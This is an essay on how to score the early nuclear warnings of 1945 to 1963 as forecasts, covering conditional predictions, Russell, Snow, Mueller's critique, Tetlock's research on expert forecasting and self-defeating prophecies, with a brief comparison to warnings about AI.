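# How to Score a Warned Catastrophe That Did Not Occur: The Early Nuclear Alarm

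## What the early nuclear warnings said

Between 1945 and about 1963, physicists, philosophers and novelists, some of whom had helped build the bomb, warned that nuclear weapons would bring catastrophe unless nations changed how they dealt with one another. The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, and by the mid-1950s both countries had hydrogen bombs roughly a thousand times as powerful as the first ones. The warnings of this period are known here as the early nuclear alarm, and the war they warned of has not happened.

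People still argue over the episode because they want to use it as evidence. A decisive-era claim is a claim that the present age will settle humanity's long-run future to an unusual degree, and one natural check is to see how earlier claims like it turned out. Some philosophers have built a formal argument on this check. A track record is a list of past claims of one kind, each marked by how it turned out. The base rate is the share of entries that turned out a given way, and it gives a starting probability for the next case. If two of twenty earlier claims proved right, a new one starts at one in ten, before anybody looks at its particulars. The cases on the list are the reference class, and somebody has to choose them. A warning about nuclear war could be listed with religious prophecies of the end of the world or with engineers' warnings about unsafe dams, and there is no reason to expect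 the same base rate from both lists.

Most warnings of catastrophes that did not occur are easy to score. If a preacher names a day for the catastrophe and the day passes, the prediction failed. The early nuclear alarm is harder to score. Some people consider it a failed prophecy, some think the warning helped prevent the catastrophe, and others think the danger was real and nobody yet knows whether the catastrophe will happen. They disagree partly about probability and history, and partly because people have not checked what the warners claimed.

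What needs checking, mostly, is whether a forecast had a condition attached. An unconditional forecast is a claim that an event will happen whatever people do; an astronomer who predicts an eclipse makes one. A conditional forecast is a claim that an event will happen, or has some stated probability, if a stated condition holds. A doctor who tells a patient that he will lose his foot unless he stops smoking has made no mistake if the patient stops and keeps the foot. In symbols, with W for war by some date and C for a change of course:

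P(W) = P(W | no C) × P(no C) + P(W | C) × P(C)

Suppose a forecaster thinks war is 90% likely if governments do not act and 5% likely if they do, and sees an 80% chance that they will act. Her overall probability of war is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.22. She can sincerely say that war is almost certain unless governments act, and still expect peace. None of the people below gave such numbers, but several wrote sentences that only make sense as conditional forecasts of this kind.

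### From the Franck Report to the clock

The earliest of the texts predates the first test explosion. On 11 June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory finished *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), a secret memorandum urging the US government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. *The Franck Report* predicted that, without effective international control, a nuclear arms race was "certain to ensue" once the United States revealed the weapon, and would be on in earnest by the following morning. Other nations might need three or four years to make up the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even. The report was less confident that the arms race would lead to war, which it called only "likely" and did not date.

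The Franck Report based its argument for that further step on the danger of surprise attack. A country that feared being outgunned might feel an overwhelming temptation to strike first, perhaps by hiding bombs in American cities in advance. The committee doubted that fear of retaliation would restrain it, since American bombs would have to travel by air and might have to find a scattered population. Missiles and submarines later weakened that premise considerably. The preamble uses stronger language, saying that nations are on a path that "must lead to total mutual destruction" unless they agree to bar the race. "Likely" is probably the committee's considered view, because even an overwhelming temptation to strike does not make an attack certain, but the preamble can still be quoted as prophecy.

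The first predicted step happened roughly on schedule. In *Has Man a Future?*, Russell (1961) looked back on the memorandum with admiration and pointed out that the Soviet bomb had taken almost exactly four years.

Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, was the most persistent of those who warned about the bomb, but his forecasts varied. He wrote his first essay on the subject, *The Bomb and Civilization*, within days of Hiroshima and learned of the Nagasaki bomb while writing it; the Bertrand Russell Research Centre dates its publication to 18 August 1945. Russell (1945) wrote that mankind would either perish or acquire "some slight degree of common sense". In the next paragraph he forecast a disaster short of extinction, in which the next war would wipe out the large cities and leave small farming communities living as people did in the Dark Ages. He gave no date for the war. The essay's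 only time limit was for the remedy, an international authority with sole control of the bomb, which he thought men could create only during the few years before other countries caught up.

This forecast is conditional, but Russell also thought the condition was unlikely to be met. He called the plan "Utopian" because he thought neither Washington nor Moscow would pool its weapons. The best he could hope for, and "perhaps" expect, was that one power would come out of the next world war strong enough to keep the peace. In the formula above, this puts P(no C) close to one, so the "unless" barely changes the forecast. In August 1945 Russell seems to have expected another world war, even though he phrased his warning as a conditional.

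Three months later he was calmer. In a speech to the House of Lords on 28 November 1945, he described the ruin of cities throughout the civilized world as "a real probability" unless nations abolished war; making it rare would not be enough. But he also said that he did not think it unduly optimistic to suppose there would be no great war within ten years. This forecast from the best-known alarmist of the period had a deadline and was correct, so it belongs on any track record that includes his gloomier statements. Russell reprinted the speech in full in 1961 and saw "nothing to withdraw" in it.

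Two other famous warnings from these years are much harder to score. In May 1946, Albert Einstein, raising money for a committee of atomic scientists, telegraphed that the atom had changed everything except the way people think, and that the world was therefore drifting toward catastrophe. The word "drifting" implies that catastrophe would come if nobody changed course, but he gave no date or probability. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a review that scientists founded after Hiroshima, put a clock on its cover in 1947 with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. In 1953, after both superpowers had tested thermonuclear devices, the hands stood at two minutes. The change signaled greater danger, but a reader cannot convert the minutes into years or a probability, and so cannot show that either setting was wrong.

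In his 1950 essay "The Future of Mankind", Russell predicted that before the end of the century, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would have happened: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single world government with a monopoly of the major weapons. None of them had happened by 2000. In 2021 a writer for the magazine UnHerd marked the prediction as wrong and suggested, half in jest, what the unforeseeable thing might have been, including providence, the lasting appeal of family and nation, and the fall of the Soviet Union.

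The mark seems fair. "Quite unforeseeable" could excuse nearly any miss, and a forecaster who wants to rely on such a clause ought to give some idea of what would trigger it. Russell was nearly sure that the world could not stay divided and armed for another fifty years, but it did. He did not say how likely he thought war was compared with world government. The failure of his three-way forecast therefore counts heavily against his belief that a divided, armed world could not last, but only indirectly against any probability he might have given to war.

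### After the hydrogen bomb

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini that was more powerful than its builders had expected, and the fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the announced danger zone. The following month, according to McMaster University's *Man's Peril* (2019), a correspondent named David Lewes encouraged Russell to speak about the tests on the BBC. He did so that December, and Humanists UK traces the Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955 to the broadcast. At the end of the version on Speakola, an archive of speeches, Russell tells his listeners that if they cannot set their quarrels aside, "nothing lies before you but universal death". The ending of *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), as published by Pugwash, the scientists' movement that grew out of it, warns instead of "the risk of universal death". The manifesto's eleven signatories,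 most of them physicists, thus made a weaker claim than Russell had made on his own. The co-signers may have wanted the change, or Russell may have reconsidered.

The Manifesto is the most careful of the public warnings. For nuclear war to end humanity, three things would have to happen: a world war, the use of nuclear weapons in that war, and a death toll that leaves no survivors. The Manifesto says how likely the second and third are. It says nuclear weapons would "certainly be employed" in any future world war, because promises not to use them would lapse once the fighting started, and that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly" end the human race. Of the experts who had issued warnings, it says, "None of them will say that the worst results are certain." It gives no estimate of the chance of a world war, so readers cannot calculate an overall probability of extinction from it.

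Russell's 1961 book is darker in tone (he writes of a nuclear age in which the human race "may soon be dying") but similar in this respect. By then he had official casualty figures. In 1958 the US Secretary of Defense, summarizing a Pentagon report, had estimated that a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact would kill 160 million Americans, 200 million Russians and everybody in Britain and Western Europe. James Gavin, an American general, had told a Senate subcommittee in 1956 that an all-out attack on Russia would cause several hundred million deaths, mostly in the Soviet Union or in Western Europe depending on the wind. These estimates of how bad a war would be contain no information about how likely one was, though readers can easily feel that they do.

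### Snow's certainty

The warning most often cited as a failed prediction came from C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had been a scientist and then a government official for twenty years. He gave it in a 1960 speech about the moral duties of scientists. The economist Thomas Schelling opened his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), with the story. According to Schelling, the *New York Times* reported on its front page Snow's claim that thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. Schelling added that nobody at the time appeared to find the claim extravagant, and that the certainty had since been "compounded more than four times, and no nuclear war".

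In his speech *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, Snow started from what scientists know through their own work. They know that making plutonium is relatively easy, and that a dozen or more states could equip themselves with bombs in perhaps six years. They also know that if enough states make enough of these weapons, some will blow up, "through accident, or folly, or madness", and Snow claimed for this "the certainty of statistical truth". He then set out what he called an either-or. The first option was to restrict nuclear armaments, beginning "just as a token" with an agreement to stop testing, and he admitted that this carried risks. The alternative was no agreement on tests and an accelerating arms race that other countries would join. China and several more states would have a stock of bombs within six years at most, and within ten years at most, he said, "some of those bombs are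 going off."

Schelling's retelling kept the forecast conditional but changed the event to thermonuclear war, which Snow did not mention in the speech. Snow predicted that some bombs would explode, possibly by accident, and read literally, "those bombs" are the ones belonging to the new nuclear states. Snow called such an explosion a disaster, and it might start a war, but it might also destroy only one airfield. Schelling's condition was drastic cuts, which is more demanding than the first step Snow asked for, a token agreement on tests. The phrase "mathematical certainty" in Schelling's version does not occur in the speech, where Snow's word was "statistical". Schelling was citing a newspaper, so the phrase may have been a reporter's, or Snow may have used it to a reporter.

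This does not excuse Snow, who used the word "certainty" more than once and said he was speaking as responsibly as he could. Later events combined parts of both his branches. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing everywhere except underground, but the arms race continued. China exploded its first bomb in 1964, but the many new nuclear states Snow expected did not appear on his timetable. If the 1963 treaty was the agreement he wanted, the condition for his forecast was not met and the forecast lapsed. If the treaty was too weak to count, he was wrong, since ten years passed without any such explosion. Snow did not predict a thermonuclear war, so neither reading should count the absence of one against him.

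The table sets the warnings side by side, with Schelling's version of Snow as the last row.

| Warning | Event foretold | Deadline | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues, June 1945 | Arms race, then nuclear war | Race: at once. War: none | No effective international control | Race "certain", war "likely" |
| Russell, August 1945 | Ruin of civilization, or of everyone | None; a few years in which to act | Nations do not end war | None given |
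| Russell, November 1945 | Ruin of cities across the civilized world | None; no great war expected for ten years | Nations do not abolish war | "A real probability" |
| Einstein, 1946 | Catastrophe | None | People go on thinking as before | None given |
| *Bulletin* clock, 1947 and 1953 | "Midnight" | None | None stated | None; seven minutes, then two |
| Russell, 1950 | Extinction, barbarism or world government | End of the century | Nothing "quite unforeseeable" | Near certainty for the three together |
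| Manifesto of 1955, in the text from Pugwash | End of the human race | None | A war with hydrogen bombs | "Quite possibly" |
| Snow, 1960 | Some bombs go off | Ten years at most | No test agreement, a faster race, more nuclear states | "Certainty" |
| Snow, as Schelling reported him | Thermonuclear war | Within the decade | No drastic cuts in armaments | "Mathematical certainty" |

### Four claims that people run together

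Somebody who says that the nuclear alarmists were wrong, or right, may have any of four claims in mind.

One claim is that war will come by a certain date. Hardly anyone in the table said this. Snow gave a date, but he attached a condition and was talking about explosions rather than war. Russell gave a date in 1950, but he allowed for a world government instead of the catastrophe. Schelling's summary of Snow comes closest to an unconditional, dated prediction of nuclear war, but it also contains an "unless".

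A much more common claim is that war will come unless something changes. Scoring it requires knowing how much change would have been enough, and the warners differed enormously on that. Snow would have started with a token agreement on tests, while Russell wanted war abolished and the bombs put under an international authority. In 1963 governments arguably made the kind of start Snow wanted, but they never came close to what Russell wanted, so his forecast of war has applied since 1945. He set no date for the war in either of his 1945 texts, so its absence to date counts against those forecasts but does not quite refute them.

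The Manifesto's central claim is that a nuclear war is possible and would be terrible. A long peace is some evidence of how likely war was in each year, but not of how many people a war would have killed, and it can hardly show that war was impossible.

Snow and Russell also claimed that the era was decisive, meaning that the people alive at the time would settle how things go for everyone afterwards. Snow said that scientists' work "will decide whether we live or die", and Russell made the claim whenever he wrote of a few years in which the choice would stay open. This is different from predicting a war, because people could fix the future for good without one, and the world could recover from a nuclear war. The signatories of 1955 thought that the world might recover within a few centuries even if everybody in London, New York and Moscow were exterminated. They were frightened because they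 believed that hydrogen bombs could do much worse.

As of October 2026, no nuclear weapon has exploded in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945, and there has been no third world war. Nations have not abolished war either, no international authority controls nuclear weapons, and nine states have them.

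## The view that the alarm was a failed prophecy

The simplest way to score the early nuclear alarm is as a miss, because people predicted a catastrophe that has not come. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists the ways industrial technology was going to destroy civilization, starting with nuclear war, followed by pollution, overpopulation and global warming, with artificial intelligence as the latest entry. Global warming fits poorly on a list of failures, since it is still going on. A reader who has watched several alarms come to nothing will probably not take the next one very seriously.

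A list like this does not show what each warner claimed or why the warners might have been wrong. John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, has worked out both parts of the case in much more detail.

### Mueller's collection of misses

Mueller (2010) opened *Atomic Obsession* with predictions of nuclear disaster that had not come true, and he gave more in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, an essay on the Cato Institute's website. The essay includes Snow's "certainty" and Russell's three-way forecast of 1950. Some of the other predictions are easier to score.

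During the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy said there might be "ten, fifteen, twenty" countries with a nuclear capacity by 1964. At the end of 1964 there were five, and there are still fewer than ten. Before China had the bomb, a director of the CIA said that nuclear war would become "almost inevitable" once China got it. China got it in 1964, so this is a conditional forecast whose condition came true, which is unusual among these warnings. He set no deadline, but "almost inevitable" is hard to reconcile with 62 years without such a war. In 1960, the strategist Herman Kahn thought it "most unlikely" that the world could live with an uncontrolled arms race for decades. His forecast is harder to score because people can argue about whether the race was still uncontrolled after the treaties that began in 1963.

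The worst predictions came later. In 1974 a scientist said people would have to expect, every four or five years, a nuclear explosion that killed a lot of people. At that rate there should have been ten to thirteen by now, and there have been none. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, then the most eminent American theorist of power politics, said that the world was moving "ineluctably" toward a strategic nuclear war and that nothing could be done to prevent it. Because he allowed for no way to avoid the war, his prediction can't be defended as a warning that worked.

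Mueller's collection runs from the 1940s to the 1980s and beyond. The forecasts that failed most clearly either came too late to belong to the early alarm or, like Kennedy's, were about the number of nuclear states. The case that the warnings of 1945 to 1963 were failed predictions of war therefore has to rest mainly on the CIA director, on Russell's three-way forecast, and on Snow if the 1963 test ban was too weak to count. This list is shorter than Mueller's, but the public had reason to take these three people seriously.

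### Why Mueller thinks the warners were wrong

Mueller thinks these forecasts failed because the forecasters misunderstood what makes states fight, not because they were unlucky. He had made the historical part of the argument in *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989), where he compared war between developed countries to dueling and slavery, institutions that people once took for granted and then came to find repulsive. He argued that the First World War did much to discredit war in Europe and that the Second owed a great deal to Hitler, so a third was already unlikely in 1945, with or without the bomb.

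In the later works Mueller applied this to the Cold War. He argued that leaders who had just lived through the Second World War would have feared another major war even without nuclear weapons, and that the Soviet Union hoped to gain by revolution and subversion. Mueller's Cato essay cites the historian Vojtech Mastny, who concluded from the Warsaw Pact's documents that nuclear deterrence was "irrelevant" to an enemy who did not want a major war. George Kennan, who devised the American policy of containing the Soviet Union, said much the same in 1987. According to Mueller, the warners inferred from what the other side's weapons could do that it was desperate to use them. He thinks that people start wars, and that the warners were wrong to treat weapons and arms races as causes in their own right.

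Mueller makes a similar argument about the spread of the bomb. Snow expected a dozen or more nuclear states because he knew that making plutonium was relatively easy. Mueller answers that dozens of technically capable countries considered a nuclear arsenal but very few built one, because the weapons are expensive, provoke the neighbors and have little military use. This seems to be the strongest part of Mueller's case. Snow was right about the physics, but his forecast also depended on what governments would want, and he was wrong about that. A reader who posted *Notes on Atomic Obsession* to an online forum in 2019 agreed that the weapons had spread less and mattered less than most people in the 1940s expected. He said he had overrated them himself until about a year before.

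The argument about war is weaker, because it mostly concerns deliberate aggression. *The Franck Report* warned that a country might strike first out of fear, and Snow worried about accident, folly and madness. Neither danger requires anyone to want a war, so both could have existed even if Mastny is right that the Soviet Union never meant to attack. Mastny also found that every Warsaw Pact scenario began with an attack by NATO. Mueller rightly quotes this as evidence that Moscow had no aggressive plans, but it also suggests that Soviet planners expected to be attacked, which is the kind of fear *The Franck Report* warned about.

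Mueller then offers a choice: "Either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated." Many possibilities lie between these two. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since 1945, the chance of avoiding one until 2026 would be about 44%, which would not be extraordinary luck. The long peace is strong evidence against Morgenthau and anyone else who thought war likely within a decade or two, and only weak evidence against those who thought the danger was real but modest in any one year. It is even weaker evidence against the Manifesto's claim about what a war would do. Mueller himself says that disasters "were certainly possible", and he comes close to saying that some of the worry was useful when he adds that a healthy appreciation of the dangers led in time to better practices in strategy and safety.

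Still, people did not hear the warnings as claims about a modest annual risk. Robert Jervis, an authority on nuclear strategy, reviewed Mueller's book in *Or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying* and wrote that the most startling characteristic of the era was "that we are still here." If survival startled him, many informed people must have expected catastrophe, and a track record should show that they were surprised.

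### Warnings that cannot fail

Defenders of the alarm often say that the warning worked or that the danger has not passed. Either may be true, but if war would have proved the warners right, and peace shows that they were heeded or that the war is still to come, no outcome could count against them. A preacher whose predicted doomsday passes quietly can say that the congregation's prayers saved the world. Most people would want some evidence for that, and those who count the alarm as a miss want the same kind of evidence from Russell's admirers. Without it, a track record would contain only hits and excused misses, and its base rate would be worthless.

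In *The AI messiah*, Ryan Briggs (2022) applied the comparison with preachers to warnings about AI. He asked readers to imagine a man who says that God is coming to earth, maybe in 20 years and maybe in 200. The man says that people will all die, or worse, if they are not ready, and that they will have heaven on earth if they are. Briggs thinks that most arguments for spending heavily on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, have the same form. He gives such claims a weight very close to zero because humanity has heard many of them and all have been wrong so far. Surveys of experts in the worried community would not move him much, since anyone who deferred to such experts in the past would have been wrong.

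The nuclear alarm partly fits this form. The Manifesto of 1955 ends by promising "a new Paradise" if people can forget their quarrels and warning of the risk of universal death if they cannot. Jonathan Schell's widely read 1982 essay likewise says that people will either end everything or wake up and rid the earth of nuclear weapons.

But the fact that two claims share a form is weak evidence that they deserve the same odds. The preacher has no evidence that his god is coming, while the signatories of 1955 could point to two ruined cities and to fallout on a Japanese fishing boat. When readers pressed Briggs on his reference class, he described it as claims that a god-like creature is coming, perhaps soon, and that people will perish or flourish depending on how they prepare. The bomb is not a creature, so the nuclear alarm falls outside that class. One commenter suggested a wider class that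 includes all kinds of sudden and enormous change, and imagined a physicist in 1942 who says that atomic weapons are coming and might end humanity. That physicist would have been right that the weapons were coming. The dispute is then about which class to use, and counting failed prophets will not settle it.

Another reply objected to the counting itself. Cold Button Issues' *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* points out that people can only look back on apocalypses that failed, because a successful one leaves nobody to look back. The author cites the "anthropic shadow" of Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, who argue that survivors will tend to underestimate risks of this kind. A commenter responded by imagining people who each flip a biased coin hundreds of times and, if any heads come up, paint a blue tile red with some probability. Those who still have a blue tile will, on average,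 have seen fewer heads than the bias predicts. But the best estimate of the bias is still the share of heads, and the tile's color adds no information once the flips are known. The author replied that a person can see a red tile but cannot see himself dead, and the exchange ended there.

Judging the early nuclear alarm may not require settling the question of the selection effect. Most of the early warnings were about ruined cities and a collapse of civilization, and Russell in 1945 expected small farming communities to survive. Those survivors would have known that the warnings had been right. The selection effect matters much only for the warnings of extinction, which came mainly after the hydrogen bomb.

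Critics have also attacked the *Bulletin*'s clock. In January 2007, after the editors had moved the hands to five minutes to midnight, Ernest Lefever of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative research institute, wrote in *Doomsday, Anyone?* (*Washington Times*, 2007) that "the doomsday crowd has a poor track record" and that prophets of doom are always wrong. He listed earlier settings of the hands but named no failed prediction, because the settings were never predictions. Critics can fairly say that the *Bulletin* should therefore get no credit for the clock in a track record, since its settings cannot be right or wrong.

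Lefever did not consistently follow his own rule. A few paragraphs before the line about prophets, he warned that nuclear weapons in the hands of terrorists or rogue regimes "still pose a grave danger". He also praised Herman Kahn as a clear-headed man who dismissed the prophets of doom, but Mueller lists Kahn among the failed alarmists.

### What Tetlock's experts said when they missed

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how experts behave after a forecast fails. He had watched political advisers misjudge the 1980s, the liberals because they were sure Reagan was a dangerous idiot and the conservatives because they were sure the Soviet Union was permanent. Both groups explained their mistakes away. Psychologists call this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", according to the summary of Tetlock's 2007 talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*. People in one learn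 nothing from what happens because they can fit any outcome to their existing beliefs.

So Tetlock decided to keep score, and over almost twenty years he collected forecasts from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. Collins describes the method in *Expert Political judgment*. Each question had three possible outcomes, for example that a government would lose ground, keep its position or gain at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), by Tetlock and several colleagues, gives the total as about 29,000 predictions. Other accounts give 82,361, probably because they count the three ratings on each question separately.

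Tetlock published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Simple algorithms did better than the experts, though Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, adds that non-experts did worse still. The experts differed most in how they thought. Tetlock called those who drew on many small ideas foxes and those who knew "one big thing" hedgehogs. Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), which he wrote with Dan Gardner, confirms that the hedgehogs did worst. In the scores that Overcoming Bias's *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reproduces, where higher is better, hedgehogs got −0.025 and blind guessing, labelled "Chimps", got −0.01.

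The experts' beliefs made much less difference. Being on the left or the right had no significant effect, and their position on a scale from "doomsters" to "boomsters" had only a weak one. Extremists of all kinds did somewhat worse than moderates, and famous experts did slightly worse than obscure ones. These results give some reason to discount Russell and Snow for being famous and very sure of themselves, but hardly any for being gloomy. They also give reason to be cautious about trusting a base rate instead, because a rule that projected a broad base rate from the recent past scored −0.045, which was worse than the hedgehogs.

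Tetlock also collected the experts' excuses. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, lists three from his fourth chapter: the timing was off, it was a close call, and it was bad luck. Tetlock gives another in the book's first chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*. Some supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq granted that they had overestimated Saddam Hussein's arsenal but said they had made "the right mistake", because it was prudent to err on that side.

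A nuclear alarmist could use all four excuses today, and an optimist could have used them if war had broken out in, say, 1983. The table gives invented examples of both.

| Excuse | The alarmist, after decades of peace | The optimist, after a war in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| The timing was off | The war is still to come | I was right for 38 years |
| It was a close call | It nearly happened in 1962 | The leaders nearly stopped it |
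| It was bad luck | War was likely, and the world got lucky | War was very unlikely, and the world got unlucky |
| It was the right mistake | Better to fear a war that never comes | Better to take a small risk than to live in fear |

A fair judge would accept excuses of this kind for both failed and successful forecasts, or for neither. Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts had failed relied on them much more than experts whose forecasts had come true, who seldom volunteered that they had only just been right. He subtitled a 1998 paper on the subject "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right".

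An excuse can still be true. Tetlock uses the Cuban missile crisis as an example that nobody can score to everyone's satisfaction, because the verdict on Kennedy depends partly on a hunch about whether he was skillful or lucky. His remedy was to ask many questions and apply the same scoring rule to everyone, hoping that good and bad luck would cancel out. That remedy is not available for the nuclear alarm, which consists of perhaps a dozen well-known warnings about one history, most without a deadline.

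### The people who were not alarmed

If the same rule applies to everyone, confident claims in favor of nuclear weapons should be scored too. Ward Wilson, a critic of the weapons, lists some in Realist Revolt's *Wrong Guesses*. James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, said the bomb would "assure ultimate success in negotiations", but the United States then failed to get its way over the shape of postwar Europe. General Thomas Farrell called it the "winning weapon", but the United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan. J. Robert Oppenheimer supposedly told friends the bomb would make war impossible, and by Wilson's count there have been more than a hundred wars since 1945. Advocates also said nobody would dare attack a nuclear state, but Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982.

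Wilson's scoring is about as rough as Mueller's. Oppenheimer's remark is hearsay, and if he made it, he may have meant war between great powers, in which case it has held up rather well. The attacks of 1973 and 1982 were on occupied territory and a distant colony, and a defender of deterrence could say that it was only ever claimed to protect homelands. This is the kind of excuse Tetlock collected, and it may be a good one. A judge who accepts it should also accept, in Snow's defense, that he never predicted a thermonuclear war.

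Winston Churchill is a harder case for Mueller. In 1955 Churchill said that safety would be "the sturdy child of terror", meaning that mutual fear would keep the peace. The peace has lasted, so by the standard that makes Morgenthau wrong, Churchill has been right so far. Mueller marks him wrong along with Einstein, because he thinks the peace had other causes. Mueller may be right about the causes, but he judges the alarmists by what happened and Churchill by why it happened. Under a consistent test, either the alarmists could earn some credit for their reasons or Churchill would count as right so far.

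Mueller has made forecasts too. He wrote in 2010 that nuclear proliferation was unlikely to accelerate, and no country has acquired nuclear weapons since North Korea, which first tested one in 2006. His older thesis, that developed countries were giving up war with one another, looked stronger before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, starting the largest war in Europe since 1945. He could reply that Russia was an exception, or that the trend was always going to be uneven.

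## The view that a warning can succeed by proving false

Most of the people who raised the early nuclear alarm wanted governments to behave differently, and people who warn of a disaster usually hope to be wrong. Marking the alarm as a failed prediction assumes that the warners were mainly trying to predict. If governments did behave differently, the decades without a nuclear war may be what the warners were trying to bring about.

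The idea is at least as old as the Book of Jonah, in which God sends Jonah to tell the Assyrian city of Nineveh that it will be overthrown in forty days. The prophecy includes no condition for sparing the city. The king orders everyone to fast and repent in case God changes his mind, and God does. Jonah is so angry that he asks to die. He says he had tried to run away because he knew God was merciful and expected the city to be spared.

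Many readers have thought that Jonah was worried about his reputation, though the text does not say so, and he had reason to be. Under the test for false prophets in Deuteronomy, a message did not come from God if what it foretold does not happen. In Jeremiah, God says that a threat against a nation lapses if the nation mends its ways. Jonah fails the first test because Nineveh was not destroyed, but he does very well under the rule in Jeremiah because the city repented. People who disagree about Russell and Snow are often applying one or the other of these standards.

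### From Nineveh to the price of wheat

In *Statistics as Applied to Human Action*, the Victorian logician John Venn used Jonah to illustrate a problem in social science. A published prediction about people gives them a new motive, whereas an almanac does not affect the planets. Venn did not attribute this problem to free will. An observer can foresee exactly what people will do, and even tell a friend, but once those people hear the prediction "his work is undone". Better information would not have helped Jonah, because if he had announced that the city would repent and escape, it might never have repented. Venn called such prophecies "suicidal". He saw that a categorical statement "is always in danger of causing its own falsification", while a hypothetical one could cover both outcomes.

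If Venn is right, a public forecast about people who are listening to it may need an "unless" to be true. An "unless" in a nuclear warning is therefore not necessarily an escape clause that forecasters added to protect themselves.

The American sociologist Robert Merton took up the phrase in a 1936 paper on unintended consequences, credited it to Venn, and added a historical case. Marx had predicted that wealth would concentrate and workers would grow poorer. Socialist agitation helped workers organize and bargain together, which slowed both trends. Marx was not trying to save capitalism, so a prophecy can defeat itself even when the prophet does not want it to.

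Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) discusses suicidal prophecies, which prevent their own fulfillment, only in a footnote. The paper is about prophecies that bring about what they predict. His main example is a sound bank that fails because a rumor of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. In another example, two nations believe war between them is "inevitable". Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation helps to cause the war. Merton pointed out that the prophet will then cite events as proof that he was right all along.

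A warning of war can make war more likely as well as less, and someone who credits the nuclear alarm with the peace ought to consider both effects. *The Franck Report* warned that a frightened country might strike first. Scientific American's *Are predictions of endless war self-fulfilling?* makes the same point with Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories who foresees a civil war and keeps quiet. If he had published his prediction, one side might have attacked early to get an advantage.

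The philosopher Karl Popper used the term "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a prediction on the predicted event, whether it helped to bring the event about or to prevent it. The name suits only the first case, since the oracle frightened Oedipus's parents into abandoning him, and he therefore grew up not knowing who they were. Popper's own example in *The Poverty of Historicism* is of the second case. If everybody hears that share prices will rise for three days and then fall, people will sell on the third day and make the forecast false.

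The Oedipus effect was awkward for Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by a failed prediction. If a prediction fails because people heard it, the failure may not be evidence against the theory behind it. *Popper and the Oedipus effect* argues that he never resolved the inconsistencies this created in his work.

In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck tried to define these cases exactly, in a paper called "Reflexive Predictions". Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, quotes Buck's standard example, an economist who foresees a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. The farmers believe him and switch land to other purposes, so the glut never comes. Buck set four conditions:

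1. The prediction would have had the opposite truth value if its publicity had been different, for example if the forecaster had kept it private.
2. People needed that publicity in order to form the beliefs that moved them.
3. They believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it.
4. Something about the publicity or its effects was abnormal, or at least surprised the forecaster or the people discussing the case.

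The first condition is the most useful for the nuclear alarm, because it makes a judge ask what would have happened if Russell, Snow and the rest had said nothing. The last two fit an economist better than a prophet, because the farmers' reaction surprises the economist, whereas someone who issues a warning wants a reaction. The people of Nineveh can't have fully believed what Jonah told them. If they had been sure that the city would fall in forty days whatever they did, they would have had no reason to fast. They acted on a weaker belief, which the king expressed when he asked, "Who can tell?"

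Buck's first condition is also too strict for most real cases, since publicizing a prediction often changes the odds of an outcome without determining it. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, imagined an election in which a televised forecast raises a candidate's chance of winning from under 0.1% to over 99.9% but still does not guarantee the win. Kopec called such predictions weakly reflexive. If the nuclear warnings had any effect, they were probably weakly reflexive too.

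Kopec also worked out what we can learn from the outcome when publicity does determine it. If Snow's speech had been certain to prevent an explosion, ten years without one would have been no evidence for or against his theory of arms races. Whether a forecaster can allow for the public's reaction and still be right is a mathematical question. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani had proved a theorem about it, and they complained in *Reflexive Prediction* that Buck had misunderstood them.

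### Jonas's defense of the alarmists

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas proposed an ethics for an age of powerful technology in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. Nuclear war was among the threats he had in mind. He wrote that people prophesy doom in order to avert it, and that "it would be the height of injustice later to deride the 'alarmists'" because things had not turned out so badly. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books quoted that sentence, compared Jonas with his namesake, the prophet Jonah, and wondered whether his warnings would work as well.

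Jonas also argued that when the stakes are apocalyptic, the bad prognosis should weigh more than the good one. In a very large gamble, he thought, there are many ways to fail and few to succeed. Mistakes in evolution are tolerable because its steps are small, but modern technology takes enormous steps, and its developments gather a momentum that makes them hard to correct. He thought that nobody has the right to make the bet. A man may risk his own fortune, but "the existence or essence of man as a whole" must never be the stake. When deciding what to do, Jonas would therefore treat a possible catastrophe of this kind as certain.

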